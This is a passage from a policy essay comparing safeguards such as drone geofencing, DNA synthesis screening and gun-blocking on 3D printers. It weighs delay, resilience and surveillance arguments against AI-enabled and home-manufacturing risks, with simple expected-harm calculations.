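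A no-fly zone is even easier for a machine to recognise than a banknote, because it is defined by coordinates. The difficulty was keeping the map current. After a drone crashed into the stands at the 2015 US Open tennis tournament, DJI worked with the mapping company AirMap to add temporary restrictions, such as around stadiums during events. DJI also expanded the permanent zones in 2015 and 2016.

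No regulator had required DJI to block its drones from flying in no-fly zones. On 13 January 2025, the company stopped blocking these flights in the United States and turned the zones into what it calls "Enhanced Warning Zones". Its app now shows official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and warns pilots, who can continue anyway. DJI had already made the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024 and in three more European countries that June (DJI, 2025).

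DJI gave several reasons for no longer blocking certain flights. It said that aviation authorities now publish their own maps and enforce their own rules, that pilots know more than they did in 2013, and that the operator is legally responsible for the flight. It also pointed to Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position so that authorities can find the pilot.

These reasons are stronger for professional pilots than for careless ones. A surveyor with FAA permission to fly near an airport benefits from the change, because an out-of-date map can no longer ground the drone. Someone who bought a drone last week and has never read the rules gets only a warning, which they can dismiss. DJI itself described geofencing as a way to prevent unintentional flights into restricted airspace, the kind that a warning and a later fine are least suited to stopping.

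Remote ID also cannot trace every drone, because owners can turn it off on drones that weigh less than 250 grams, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). The week before the article, a DJI drone of that size had damaged the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The FBI expected to need other methods to find the pilot, but it did find him, and he pleaded guilty. The collision happened before DJI removed geofencing in the US, so the removal did not cause it, and geofencing was already incomplete.

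Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that the operators of hundreds of sensitive sites might have to buy equipment to stop drones. Hunterbrook has links to an investment firm, so its reports can have a financial motive, but it was right to say that DJI's decision to stop blocking flights moved some of the cost of preventing them from the manufacturer to the sites.

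In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission restricted new foreign-made drone models on national-security grounds. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* reports that the commission also wanted to strengthen American manufacturers, though it was unclear how that would happen soon. The restriction did not bring geofencing back to drones people already owned.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what the change did to airport safety, although DJI's staggered timetable would make one possible. Researchers could compare countries that lost the flight blocks in January 2024 with European countries that kept them until January 2025. If A is the yearly rate of drone sightings in restricted airspace in the first group and B is the rate in the second, the estimated effect of removing the blocks is:

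E = (A₂₀₂₄ − A₂₀₂₃) − (B₂₀₂₄ − B₂₀₂₃)

If sightings rose by eight per 100,000 drones in the first group and by three in the second, the estimate would be five extra per 100,000. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend and that people reported sightings equally well in both.

DJI ended the blocks by updating its flight apps, without needing anyone's permission. In July 2026, prosecutors asked Bambu Lab and Creality to adopt gun blocking on their home printers. If either company agreed, new management could likewise withdraw it quickly.

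### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A DNA synthesiser joins chemical units called nucleotides in whatever order its user specifies. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, compares this to printing. Scientists use the DNA to develop medicines, crops and fuels, but someone could also use it to make part of a dangerous virus or a toxin. Because the same machine can serve either purpose depending on the file, it is the closest existing counterpart to a general-purpose fabricator that could cause a catastrophe.

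Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from a central supplier. The supplier's software checks each order against a database of sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the American framework of 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers checked every overlapping stretch of 200 nucleotides. An order of n nucleotides contains this many stretches of length w:

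N = n − w + 1

An order of 1,000 nucleotides therefore contains 801 overlapping stretches of 200, or 951 of 50. A shorter stretch lets the software detect a smaller piece of a dangerous sequence, but it is also more likely to match a harmless organism, because related organisms share many genes. The framework therefore let suppliers clear matches that pose no known risk.

A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus, so a match alone is not enough reason to refuse an order. Unlike a 3D printer, which has only the file to check, the supplier also checks who the customer is. Its staff can ask about the project before they ship the order, refuse it or report it.

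### Screening inside the customer's machine

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer does not need to order it from a supplier. The manufacturer can check the buyer when it sells the machine, but it learns little from that check about who will use the machine five years later.

Benchtop DNA synthesisers are still rare, whereas home 3D printers sell in the millions. Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) lists one leading model at $292,000 and notes that it made only short strands. Forecasters who worked with the institute expected that by 2030 laboratories worldwide would buy about 92 machines that could make strands of 1,000 nucleotides, with a range of 17 to 297.

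A manufacturer can put the screening software on the machine or send each request to a central server. On-device screening keeps confidential research inside the laboratory and works without the internet, but the machine can only refuse a request. Nobody reviews the request or notices if the same user tries ten times, and the database becomes outdated unless someone updates it. A server can compare requests from many machines and alert a person, but it has to handle a lot of valuable research data.

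SecureDNA has deployed a compromise that lets benchtop synthesisers stay offline. The user submits the sequence to a server from another computer. If the server approves the sequence, it issues a digital certificate, which the user carries to the synthesiser on a small hardware token. The synthesiser makes only what the certificate covers.

This arrangement is much like a 3D printer that accepts only signed jobs, and it shows that a machine can stay offline and still depend on central approval. It would suit a laboratory that makes a few important sequences a week but would frustrate a household that prints toys every evening.

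DNA synthesisers have another advantage for regulators. The model the institute lists runs on its manufacturer's proprietary chemicals, so the manufacturer keeps dealing with its customers and could stop supplying any it distrusted. By contrast, most home 3D printers accept ordinary plastic from any shop.

### American rules from 2010 to late 2026

The US government's first screening guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary for companies, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Revised guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (2023), was also voluntary, though it noted that benchtop machines were becoming common and changing the market.

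President Biden's October 2023 order on AI led to a firmer framework, which the White House released on 29 April 2024. It made screening a condition of federal research money (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Funded laboratories would have to buy DNA and benchtop machines from companies that followed the framework. From 13 October 2026, manufacturers would also have to build screening into the machines as a required step before synthesis, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024).

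President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. His own order, issued that May, gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to ask whether a new version existed. In an open letter that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had joined American DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening compulsory (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The replacement was still unpublished when the October 2026 date for benchtop machines passed.

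The White House finally issued it on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the terms, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
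- Suppliers must check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and hold on to their records for eight years or more.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

The main change from 2024 is outside verification. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that suppliers previously vouched largely for themselves. NIST will now write the standards, test the screeners and try to get dangerous requests past them. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. California's printer law, by comparison, sets no penalty of its own.

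The policy has large gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the views of several American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new machines, and that the government encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins for old ones. New York and California likewise exempt printers that people already own. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought its minimum length left a loophole.

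The biggest gap in the screening of synthetic DNA orders is privately funded buyers. A 2024 WIRED report, in a transcript on Podchaser, cites an estimate by Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. That share overstates the protection, because a person who wants to avoid screening can look for a supplier that does not screen.

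The funder Sentinel Bio has proposed targets for 2030 that address this problem. As Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe them, more than 80 percent of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90 percent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applied only to suppliers that screen, the chance that a randomly chosen supplier would catch a dangerous order is:

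0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Someone who knew which suppliers did not screen would have no chance of being caught by screening. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to preserve some uncertainty about which suppliers have weak screening. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the usual wish to publish each company's test results.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and cover every supplier and machine manufacturer. Until they do, a later administration could rewrite the whole policy, as happened in 2025.

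### Britain, the European Union and the world market

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 and asked suppliers to follow it voluntarily. The European Commission has gone further and included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for similar legislation in the United States. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) compares these efforts with a parallel one in New Zealand and argues that American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

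EFF expects much the same from the New York and California printer laws. The argument is more convincing for DNA, because a supplier that wants federally funded customers must meet one national standard, and no large group of hobbyists builds rival machines from spare parts.

### AI-redesigned proteins and the screening software

Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known sequences, so AI tools that redesign proteins could weaken it, just as AI-designed gun parts could weaken screening against a library of known guns. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with four DNA synthesis companies, in which existing screening tools missed thousands of AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern.

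The researchers alerted the software's developers, who worked with them on updates before the study appeared in *Science*. Donlon reported that in a second trial the updated tools caught 97 percent of the sequences the team considered most dangerous. The redesigned proteins existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The 3 percent miss rate could therefore overstate the danger, or understate it if working versions were more likely than non-working ones to escape detection.

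The repair is encouraging for detection in general, because the developers' software could recognise most of the redesigned proteins without an exact copy of each one. Columbia University's detectors similarly recognised altered copies of known conversion devices. But there were only a few developers, they cooperated in confidence, and they could update software that screens orders from many customers. A printer manufacturer would have to deliver its repair to millions of machines, some of which never go online.

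The study dealt with altered versions of known threats. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one scientist thought the significant future challenge would be predicting which entirely new proteins might cause harm. New gun mechanisms pose the same problem for detection, although a designer can usually test a gun part more easily than a protein.

### Where gun printing fits

The acceptable error rate depends heavily on what one failure can do. If people make n attempts, the safeguard misses a share m of them, and each success causes harm h, the expected harm is:

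H = n × m × h

Suppose a printer check misses 10 percent of 1,000 attempts to print a gun. It stops 900 guns but lets through 100, which is a serious failure. Now suppose that a single DNA order could lead to a million deaths. If screening has a 3 percent chance of missing that order, the expected toll is 30,000 deaths. That figure is too high as a forecast, because turning the DNA into a weapon would still take difficult laboratory work, but it explains why governments accept more inconvenience and expense for DNA than they would for a desktop printer.

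3D printer manufacturing is concentrated, as copier manufacturing is, but gun designers do not cooperate with safeguards as banknote designers do. Recognising gun designs is more like screening DNA, since both involve a catalogue of known items and a growing number of variations. A pilot who defeats a drone's geofence gets one flight or a series of photographs, while an owner who unlocks a printer once can make guns for other people for years. An unlocked DNA synthesiser can also be used repeatedly, but laboratories own far fewer of these machines than there are 3D printers, and the manufacturers can keep track of most buyers.

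| Condition | Banknotes and copiers | Drones near airports | Benchtop DNA synthesisers | Printed guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Few large companies | One dominant company | Few specialised companies | Four companies sell most home printers, but owners can build their own |
| A recognisable target | Excellent, because the issuer designs the mark | Excellent, because zones are coordinates | Good for known sequences and fair for redesigned ones | Good for known conversion devices, less certain for frames and poor for new designs |
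| Online connection | Not needed for each job | Needed to update maps | Needed to approve jobs, though a token can carry approval to an offline machine | Needed for library updates, but many owners stay offline |
| Value of evasion | Moderate, since fake notes must still fool people | Usually low | Low for nearly everyone and extreme for a very few | High for people who cannot buy a gun and for those who sell them |
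| Severity of one failure | Small financial loss | Usually none, but possibly an air crash | Possibly a pandemic | Usually one gun, which can kill several people |

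## Whether a safeguard that only delays is worth having

Most controls on printed guns weaken over time. Copies of banned files circulate, designers release parts that no detector has been built to recognize, and owners keep their old printers. These controls can still prevent harm while they last, and governments can use the time to prepare. The value of the delay depends largely on how much damage a single successful attempt can do.

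### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a bleak account of what happens when dangerous abilities become easy to acquire. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

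Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it, and governments could not have removed glass, metal and batteries from daily life.

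His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The danger comes from three features of the present world:

- States cannot monitor people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from committing a serious crime.
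- No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

A technology can be a black ball if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the product were one bulky nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably collapse within a few years if it were a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release.

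Printed guns are far below either threshold. A home machine that could make such a pathogen would be above it, and Bostrom suggests keeping such machines out of private hands. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA as a service, instead of synthesisers being sold to anyone who wants one.

That works only while the dangerous step requires special equipment. Bostrom concludes that if the ingredients are everywhere, general protection requires policing that can stop almost any attempt before it succeeds. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and passes suspicious scenes to an officer, who can send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would have to be in place beforehand, because the warning might come only hours or days before an attack.

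Bostrom does not recommend building the surveillance system, and he acknowledges that it could protect despots and suppress unpopular opinions. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Objections to the surveillance remedy

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The nuclear record gives him some support, since only nine states have the bomb and no terrorist group is believed to have had one. Bostrom would answer that we were lucky the bomb turned out to be hard to make. Printed guns do not settle the argument because, although they have become much easier to make, they are not weapons of mass destruction.

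A second objection is that repression could make more people want destruction. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* names this after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. The concern is reasonable, though a novel is weak evidence for it. Surveillance that cut the share of attackers who succeed from 10 percent to 1 percent would still backfire if it made more than ten times as many people want to attack.

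Ćirković would rather map future technologies, so that governments can find the dangerous ones and deal with them individually. He compares this to a mechanic who knows which part of a car is likely to fail and doesn't need to replace them all. The map would be useful, but a detailed one would also show attackers where to look.

### Using a delay to build defences

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier but rejects permanent restriction as the answer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that restricting the most advanced models is feasible because they require enormous computing resources, but that restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, becomes harder every year. The cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly after someone first achieves it.

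Toner calls the period between those two points an "adaptation buffer". People know what attackers will soon be able to do, and most attackers cannot do it yet. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability or by predicting it earlier. If B is the length of the buffer and L is the time needed to build a defence, both counted from the first clear warning, the period without protection is:

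E = L − B (or zero, if the defence is ready in time)

Printed guns show how easily governments can waste a buffer. The Liberator was a clear warning in 2013, and the steep rise in new designs came in 2021, so the buffer lasted about eight years. The first ban on selling unblocked printers will start in 2029 at the earliest, which leaves roughly eight years after the rise without that protection, and longer for printers already in homes. Governments took other steps in the meantime, including regulating kits, but they spent much of the buffer in court over files that people had already copied.

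AI may allow much less time. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in important software. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, argued that even the most aggressive spending on defence would not close the gap by then, and that 18 months was optimistic. That fits a British government finding, reported by the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If better defences take three years to build, a six-month buffer leaves two and a half years of exposure.

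Toner admits that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. She still prefers it, because a permanent restriction would have to become more invasive each year as more people acquired the means to evade it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures into three kinds. Society can make harmful use harder or riskier (avoidance), stop the use from causing harm (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). Against fraudulent emails, for example, a company can hide staff contact details, train staff to spot fakes, and plan how to recover from a theft. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account of the same ideas, uses road safety as a precedent. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving brought road deaths down from around 1970, even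 though the number of vehicles kept growing.

The comparison gives reason for optimism about what adaptation can achieve, but less about how quickly. By 1970, people had been driving for more than half a century and could learn from frequent accidents that each killed a few people. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that society took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood.

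### Resilience or restricted access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that governments should reject policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, because the knowledge to build it is already widespread and enforcement would become more draconian as costs fell. They add that such policies would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that one leak or flaw could affect everyone. They favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from attacks and accidents.

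Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not rule out controls on physical goods. They endorse restrictions on dangerous biological materials and equipment because these work whether or not the attacker used AI. By that reasoning, checks on ammunition or DNA orders count as resilience. A compulsory lock in a home printer is harder to classify. It restricts the machine rather than the AI model, but it also moves control from the owner to the manufacturer, and Narayanan and Kapoor generally want control to stay as close to the user as possible.

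Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position less combatively. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", as long as preserving the status quo does not become the goal. This is close to the view of Toner, who wants only limited delays.

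People still disagree about whether restrictions help or hinder the building of defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that keeping advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems. This is plausible, because a government that has restricted something can claim to have dealt with it. Restrictions can also be too brief to achieve much. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of an OpenAI model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June 2026. That was too little time for almost anyone to rebuild a power company's software.

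A printer law could have the same problem. If legislators treat a sales ban in 2029 as the solution, they may neglect barrel checks and police records in the meantime. They could avoid this by putting those measures in the same law, with their own deadlines and funding.

### The same filter in two cases

The number of attempts in a year depends on how many people can make the dangerous object (N) and what share of them intend harm (p). The expected harm is then roughly:

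H = N × p × m × h

As before, m is the share of attempts that the safeguards miss, and h is the harm from each success. A filter that stops 90 percent of attempts has an m of 0.1. The table shows the effect of that filter in two invented cases, on the assumption that far fewer people want to cause a catastrophe than want to shoot someone.

| | A few deaths per success | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
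| People able to make the object (N) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share who intend harm (p) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Attempts per year | 500 | 10 |
| Average successes with the filter | 50 | 1 |
| Deaths per success (h) | 2 | 1 million |
| Expected deaths without the filter | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths with the filter | 100 | 1 million |

In the first case the filter saves 900 lives a year, and police and hospitals can deal with the attacks that remain. In the second it saves far more lives on average, so it is even more worth having, but no government could accept the result. With A independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

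P = 1 − (1 − m)ᴬ

If there are ten independent attempts a year and the filter stops 90 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is 65 percent. To bring that chance below 1 percent, the filter would have to stop about 99.9 percent of attempts.

Both cases get worse if people can try again. Suppose a blocked user can submit a different design, and each new design has a 10 percent chance of passing the filter. More than half of attackers would then succeed within seven tries. Shootings in the first case would increase about fivefold, and a catastrophe in the second would be almost certain. An offline printer, like an offline DNA synthesiser, cannot alert anyone to repeated attempts, which would be a serious weakness if the product were more dangerous than a gun.

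Growth in the number of capable people, N, also reduces the filter's benefit over time. If N doubles every year, it grows tenfold in about 3.3 years. The filter would still prevent nine attacks in ten, but a government that had built no other defences could then expect as many successful attacks as it faced before the filter.

Bostrom has another reason to expect little from partial measures. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only about 5 or 10 percent. Halving their number helps only if it brings the total below the number needed to cause devastation, and nobody knows whether that is one attacker or thousands. By the same reasoning, a tenfold reduction from a 90 percent filter would lower the risk by roughly 17 to 33 percent. These estimates are consistent with the table because they concern the chance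 that civilisation is devastated at all, while the table counts average deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations of this kind because insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of earlier ones, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for the second case. One attempt a year would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while 100 attempts would make one almost certain, and nobody can say which number of attempts is more realistic. For guns, police could at least estimate some of the numbers from the weapons they recover. The calculation is a poor forecast of catastrophe, but it shows how much more reliable a safeguard has to be when a single failure is intolerable.

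### What the time could buy, and who would pay

For guns, most of the useful defences already exist somewhere. Legislatures could use a delay to extend checks to barrels and ammunition, and police could start recording which design each printed gun came from. Pistol manufacturers could redesign models that are easy to convert to automatic fire. A redesign would keep working even if many more people could print conversion devices, though it would not affect pistols already sold.

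Defending against a home-made pathogen would require much larger preparations. Toner, who says she is not an expert in biosecurity, suggests as examples screening access to key materials, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment is still a barrier to misuse, but a weakening one. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for building the necessary institutions before an AI model with dangerous biological skills surprises governments, as Mythos did with its cyber skills.

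| Kind of defence | Printed guns | Home-made pathogens | Who would pay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Checks on barrels and ammunition, prosecution of sellers | Screening of DNA orders and equipment buyers | Dealers, suppliers and their customers |
| Defence | Pistols that resist conversion, weapons screening at likely targets | Outbreak monitoring and protective equipment | Manufacturers, building owners and governments |
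| Remedy | Emergency surgery and compensation for victims | Rapid production of vaccines and treatments | Hospitals, insurers and taxpayers |

Few of those who would pay first for a more robust society have a strong reason to do so. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that people systematically invest too little in it because everyone benefits while only a few bear the costs. For example, a company that stockpiles masks protects its competitors' customers as well as its own. Mengesha recommends borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations commit in advance to shared procedures and have a permanent place to coordinate.

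Private funding is starting to appear. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. However, a foundation connected to an AI company can choose which risks to address and when to stop. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a core part of national AI strategy, which would make it a government responsibility.

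A small levy on printers could cover some of the cost. A $5 charge on each of the nearly two million machines that China exported to the United States in 2025 would have raised almost $10 million. That could pay for a shared gun detector and independent tests of it. It would not pay for vaccine factories, and printer owners could fairly object to funding defences against something their machines cannot make.

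### How far guns are a guide

Americans already own hundreds of millions of factory-made guns, so the United States is a strange place to test a safeguard against making guns at home. Most adults who want a gun can buy a better one from a shop than they could print, and many who cannot pass a background check can borrow, steal or illegally buy one. Printing therefore appeals mainly to hobbyists, teenagers, people who want an untraceable weapon, and people with no other source.

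The supply of other guns also hides how well a filter blocks printing. Suppose that 1,000 people try to print a gun for a crime, a filter stops 900 of them, and 70 percent of those 900 get a gun some other way. Then 730 people are armed instead of 1,000. A researcher who counted only armed criminals would see a 27 percent reduction and might conclude that the filter worked badly, although it stopped 90 percent of the print jobs. The same filter would do much more good against a dangerous object that people could get only by making it.

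However, people also have less reason to defeat the filter when they can already buy guns. Someone whose printer won't make a pistol frame can look for a factory gun instead of spending a week getting around the filter. If there were no substitute, more people would try to evade the filter, and a published workaround would be more useful to them. American experience with guns could therefore understate how much a working filter would help against items with no substitute, and overstate how long it would keep working.

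With guns, governments can also learn from failure. Police can examine a printed gun that got past a filter, and engineers can add its design to the library. People may die each time a filter fails, but the next version will be better. A safeguard against a pandemic might have to work the first time, without any real failures to learn from.

Machine gun conversion devices are a better guide than pistols because their buyers can't get them lawfully from a shop, though factories abroad supply many of them. The best evidence would come from countries where all guns are hard to get. If manufacturers add blocking to all their printers to satisfy New York and California, researchers in Australia or Japan could compare police seizures of printed guns before and after. Fewer people there could switch to a factory gun, so a filter that works should produce a clearer fall in seizures.
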